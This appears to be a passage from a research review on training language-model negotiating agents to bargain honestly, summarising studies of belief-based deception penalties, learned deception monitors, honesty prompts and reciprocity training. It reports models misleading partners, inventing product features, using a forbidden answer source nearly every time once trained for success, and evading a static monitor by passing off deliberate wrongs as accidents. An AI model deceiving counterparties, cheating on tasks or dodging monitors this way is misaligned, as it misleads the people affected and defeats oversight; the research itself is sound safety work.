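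A stronger penalty would still measure changes in probability, not their consequences. Raising an asking price from $5.50 to $7.00 changes only a few characters, while an elaborate new excuse changes a whole sentence. The way to earn more with the least penalty may be to keep the original wording and make tougher offers, as happened in the salt example.

The penalty also encourages the agent to behave like the original model, whether or not that model was honest. If the original would have claimed a false limit, a trained agent that keeps doing so is not penalised for it. This seems to be a practical concern, because the five untrained models scored 1.0 to 1.3. A penalty on drift could even slow training that rewards honesty, because telling the truth would be a departure from a dishonest original model.

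Researchers could test this by repeating the training with several penalty weights, including zero, and comparing agents that earn similar profits. If agents trained with a strong penalty made fewer false claims at the same profit, the penalty would be preserving honesty, not just limiting how much the agents learned and so making them bargain less hard.

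## Training agents to bargain honestly

After their negotiators became less honest when trained for profit, Miceli-Barone and colleagues called for better-designed rewards, outside honesty constraints or explicit training against deception. Prosocial rewards (see "Dialogue agents trained by reinforcement learning"), truthful training data (see "Promises and betrayal in Diplomacy") and imitation of honest conversations (see "Language models told only to get a good deal") each address part of the problem. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues tried the more direct approach of penalising deception in the reward itself.

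### Measuring a false belief

The researchers gave pairs of language models four conversational tasks. A seller invites a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advises a patient, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two players divide books, hats and balls as in the 2017 experiment. One agent in each pair has a chance to mislead the other, which is naive in that its prompt doesn't warn it to expect deception.

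In the house task, the seller knows five facts about the house. A separate model reads the conversation and estimates what the buyer believes about each one. The measure, called belief misalignment, is

score = (buyer's errors after − buyer's errors before) / number of seller's messages.

In one example, the house is big, has a backyard and is in a quiet neighbourhood, but it has no garage or basement. The buyer starts with two errors, believing that the house has all five features. The seller answers truthfully in three messages and the buyer ends with no errors, so the score is (0 − 2)/3, or −0.67. This buyer wants a livelier neighbourhood and decides not to come. If the seller had instead called the neighbourhood lively and left the other two errors uncorrected, the buyer would have ended with three errors, giving a score of 0.33, and might have come.

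Twenty people rated 60 conversations for deceptiveness. Their ratings correlated more strongly with belief misalignment (0.79) than with the share of messages that an LLM judge labeled deceptive (0.67) or the share it labeled false (0.61).

### How often existing models deceived

Without being told to deceive, the models misled their partners in about 26% of messages, according to the judge. Abdulhai and colleagues also report that models with safety training deceived "at a rate of 43%". That figure matches the average belief score across the four tasks, which is not a share of messages, so comparing the two percentages can't show that safety training made deception more common.

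The belief scores are also hard to interpret by themselves because the researchers rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. They report that raw scores in the house task usually range from −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling was linear over that range, a seller who left the buyer no better or worse informed would score 0.67, and most of the models tested brought the buyer closer to the truth.

Comparisons between models are more useful. The table shows two Llama models before and after instruction tuning, the stage of training meant to make a model helpful and safe. Lower scores are better.

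| Task | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House showing | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Charity | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Dividing items | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Instruction tuning made both models more misleading as house sellers and less misleading as nutritionists. Abdulhai and colleagues write that tuning often increased deception in the division task too, but for these two pairs the score either halved or stayed the same.

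### Putting beliefs into the reward

The researchers then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the house task. In the general form of their method, the agent receives one reward at the end of the conversation:

reward = task success − deception penalty.

Suppose a visit is worth 1 and the penalty is the raw belief score. The honest seller in the example gets no visit and receives a reward of 0 + 0.67 = 0.67. The lying seller gets a visit and receives 1 − 0.33 = 0.67. With any heavier penalty, the honest seller would receive the higher reward.

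The table shows results on conversations not used in training. KTO trains a model on examples labelled as good or bad, and REINFORCE and PPO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Training | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of dialogues | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Imitation of filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, task success only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
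| KTO, low misalignment only | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO, both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| REINFORCE, low misalignment | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO, low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The last agent's score is 77.6% below that of the ordinary instruction-tuned model. Its task reward is about a quarter lower, which Abdulhai and colleagues describe as no significant sacrifice. The penalty may not have caused this loss, since the agent trained only for task success also had a task reward of 0.40. But judging by its label, the last agent seems not to have been rewarded for task success, so its result doesn't show what happens when profit and honesty compete within one reward. Only the KTO agent trained on both shows that, and its improvement was smaller.

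Imitating filtered dialogues, presumably the less misleading ones, halved the score and barely reduced sales. This looks like the better option for a developer worried about losing sales.

Honesty should also reduce success somewhat, because a buyer who wants a lively street gains nothing from visiting a house on a quiet one.

The researchers tested existing models on dividing items but didn't train an agent to do it. Their listeners were also always naive, so the experiment can't show whether the honest agent could compete with a dishonest one.

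### False sentences and false beliefs

An agent can easily evade a penalty on false sentences. In another of the paper's examples, a customer asks whether a laptop has a touchscreen. It doesn't, but the support agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel". By the end, the customer is wrong about three of the laptop's five features, although the judge finds no deceptive message. Feigning interest also avoids the penalty, because Ann's agent can demand the bicycle without saying anything false about it. A belief-based penalty would apply if Ben's agent came to think that Ann valued it.

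The same penalty can apply to conduct that most bargainers consider fair. Suppose the rice seller's true limit is $1.00 and the buyer's best guess of that limit is $1.40.

| Seller's conduct | Buyer's new guess | Change in buyer's error | Penalty on false sentences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing about its limit | $1.40 | 0 | No |
| Asks $1.90, with no claim about its limit | $1.50 | +$0.10 | No |
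| Says "I can't go below $1.70" | $1.70 | +$0.30 | Yes |
| Reveals its limit | $1.00 | −$0.40 | No |

An agent trained to minimise the buyer's error would reveal its limit, and the buyer could then insist on paying $1.00. The agent would earn less by staying silent than by disclosing its limit, and it could even be penalised if the buyer took its silence as a sign that the limit is high. A developer could avoid part of this problem by penalising only increases in error. The developer could also count only beliefs about facts such as the quality of the rice, and not beliefs about limits. But the agent could then bluff freely about its limit, so the developer has to decide before training starts which false beliefs matter.

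The estimated beliefs can also be wrong. In the paper's charity example, the worker never mentions that the charity has helped fewer than 100 children and lacks the team the donor imagines. Abdulhai and colleagues say their measure catches this omission because it gives a raw score of 0.25. However, the donor already held both false beliefs at the start, so they add nothing to the score. The score rises because the donor supposedly stops believing in a planned community kitchen, which the worker has talked about throughout, and starts to believe that administrative costs are high. These look like mistakes by the model that estimates beliefs. An agent trained on such scores would partly be learning to get good scores from a faulty estimator.

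### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Belief-based penalties require someone to list the relevant facts in advance. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this won't work for open-ended tasks. It traces deception to evaluators who see an agent's final answer but not how the agent produced it, so an agent that cheats can earn a higher reward than one that does the work.

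The tasks don't involve bargaining. In one, the agent plays a professional with a hidden mistake or motive and must answer a user's questions about it. In another, it answers factual questions and can access a source of correct answers that it is forbidden to use. In a third, it shops online with two restricted tools.

Li and colleagues added a monitor, a model that reads everything the agent did. The monitor must quote the suspicious behaviour, quote the evidence and explain the connection. A program confirms that the quotes are real, and a third model, the verifier, judges whether the evidence supports the accusation. The agent's reward is then

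reward = evaluator's score − λ × verified deception,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. If the evaluator's score runs from 0 to 1, a λ above 1 makes a fully verified deception unprofitable. The monitor learns as well, and earns reward for accusations that the verifier accepts.

The table gives the rate of deception in the role-play and of forbidden access in the question task.

| Model and task | Before training | Trained for task success | Trained with the monitor |
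|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, role-play | 88% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen3-4B, role-play | 81% | 77% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, role-play | 69% | 31% | 7% |
| Gemma-3-4B, questions | 0.2% | 99.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, questions | 0.9% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, questions | 0.1% | 100% | 0% |

Training for task success drove deception to nearly 100% on the questions, where the models had hardly cheated before. Li and colleagues write that this happened in all tasks, but in the role-play, deception was already common and fell in two of the three models. The monitor brought deception close to zero in every task, including the shopping task, where agents stopped using the restricted tools.

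A monitor that didn't learn worked much less well. Deception fell early in training, then rose again as agents found excuses the monitor missed. In the role-play, for example, an agent admitted a deliberate wrong but presented it as an accident. Honesty also lowered scores in the role-play, where the evaluator rated agents trained with the learning monitor below agents trained only for task success.

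Negotiation training has the same blind spot when the reward depends only on the final price. This kind of monitor should also work well for negotiation, because the agent's true limit is in its prompt. The cologne buyer had a budget of $56 but said it could "go no higher" than $30, and the monitor could quote both the budget and the claim. Feigned interest would be harder to prove because it leaves no false sentence to quote, though the agent's private reasoning might show that it planned to feign interest.

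The operator of a negotiating agent might also not want to pay for a monitor, because the agent deceives the other side and stopping it would lower the operator's earnings. In these experiments, the agent deceives the person it works for, who has good reason to want a monitor.

Rewards can also favour claims that an agent can support. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) analyses training in which a model can either produce an answer that a program checks or give an unchecked verdict. Roughly, training favours honesty if the reward for a checked answer, multiplied by the model's chance of producing one, exceeds the reward for the unchecked verdict. Suppose a selling agent receives a reward of 1 for documenting its costs, which it manages 30% of the time, and 0.4 for merely asserting them. Trying to document them yields only 0.3 on average, so the agent would learn to assert. The paper recommends setting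 a high reward for checked answers at first, because the model improves with practice, and some models that started this way stayed honest when the reward later fell.

### Asking for honesty

Telling a model to be honest takes far less work than training it, but the results are poor. Abdulhai and colleagues told models in the division task to be honest about their preferences while still maximising their gain. Belief misalignment rose in all seven models with published figures. In the instruction-tuned 8B Llama, it rose from 0.16 to 0.44, nearly as high as the 0.47 it reached when told to lie. The paper's separate table of differences gives a much smaller effect for the same model, so the figures are too inconsistent to conclude that asking for honesty backfires. In the house task, the instruction helped two of eight models.

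*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions on models that write product listings for competing shops. The models could add features to a listing, and the researchers checked these against the product's full record. Under pressure to compete, the models invented 63% to 80% of the features they added, even when instructed to be honest. Six different wordings gave no reliable improvement. A warning that lies would damage the shop's reputation did best, cutting the share of invented features to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Gemma and Llama stayed at 81% and 72%.

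Letting a model experience a penalty worked better than describing one to it. In a simulated market, misled customers could complain, and complaints lowered a shop's rating and sales. The lower rating had little effect by itself. Yang and colleagues then used a note to ask the model to reconsider its recent changes. The note appeared only after a shop's rating had fallen and didn't mention honesty. When it stayed in the model's memory, invention fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that had invented the most, and by 17 and 34 points in the others.

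Without such a penalty, honest shops are at a disadvantage. When language models acting as buyers compared an honest listing with one that added a single invented feature to the same product, even the least gullible model chose the false listing 80% of the time. Complaints can correct this because a customer eventually finds out that a jacket isn't waterproof, but the other side in a negotiation may never find out that an agent misstated its limit.

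### What honesty costs against a dishonest opponent

How much an agent gives up by bargaining honestly depends on what honesty requires. In the sealed-offer sale, a buyer that bids its true value against a seller that exaggerates loses about a quarter of its expected gain. But an agent that only has to avoid false statements can still bid low, refuse to name its limit and walk away from bad offers.

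The measured difference in how much more and less truthful language models gain from bargaining is small. *PieArena* (2026), a study of language agents in realistic negotiations, compares how often the two sides lied with how they split the gains in 3,270 runs. Telling one more lie per message than the opponent was associated with an extra 3.2 percentage points of the gains. A typical difference in lying was associated with about 2 points. The analysis controls for which models were bargaining, but it can't establish that the lies caused the gain. It also covers only successful deals, so it leaves out any lies that drove the other side away.

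Ying and colleagues' study of contract bidding suggests that honesty puts agents at a larger disadvantage. When agents applied strategies developed in one scenario to nine new ones, Qwen won 67% of contracts with guidance towards honesty and 100% with guidance towards deception. However, the agents guided towards honesty still lied often, so the comparison is between less and more dishonest agents.

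In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested cooperative agents against selfish ones. Two players repeatedly divide ten coins. Each receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values each at 1. They exchange messages and then claim coins at the same time. If they claim more than ten in total, they share the coins in proportion to their claims. After each round, both players see the hands and claims, so each can tell whether the other lied.

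The best joint strategy is to be truthful about the hands and let the winner take everything. The researchers trained some agents on their own reward, some on the sum of both rewards, and some with a method called Advantage Alignment that teaches reciprocity. This method adjusts how strongly training reinforces an action, using roughly

own result + β × own recent results × partner's result,

where each result counts as positive if it was better than expected, and β sets the strength of the second term. If the agent has recently done well, training reinforces actions that help its partner. If it has done badly, training discourages them.

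| First agent | Second agent | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards | Summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed rewards | Selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Reciprocal | Reciprocal | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Reciprocal | Selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The agents trained on summed rewards did best when paired with each other, but selfish agents exploited them badly. The reciprocal agents gave up some of the joint gain but lost little to a selfish opponent. The selfish agents in these pairings had learned to report their hands truthfully and then claim all the coins anyway, so lying wasn't the main problem. An agent that keeps conceding can therefore lose heavily even to an honest opponent.

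A selfish agent learned to lie when it was trained against a fixed, trusting partner, GPT-OSS-120B. The agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins. GPT-OSS-120B, which was set to reason only briefly, accepted this, though it could easily have checked the rule. The misrepresentation was emergent because the reward counted only coins. Another selfish agent, which Piche and colleagues trained against a fixed reciprocal partner, learned to cooperate.

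The method is still fragile. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy behaviour, and all three attempts with a different model, Olmo, broke down. It also relies on repeated rounds and on both hands being revealed after each round, and a single sale with hidden limits has neither.
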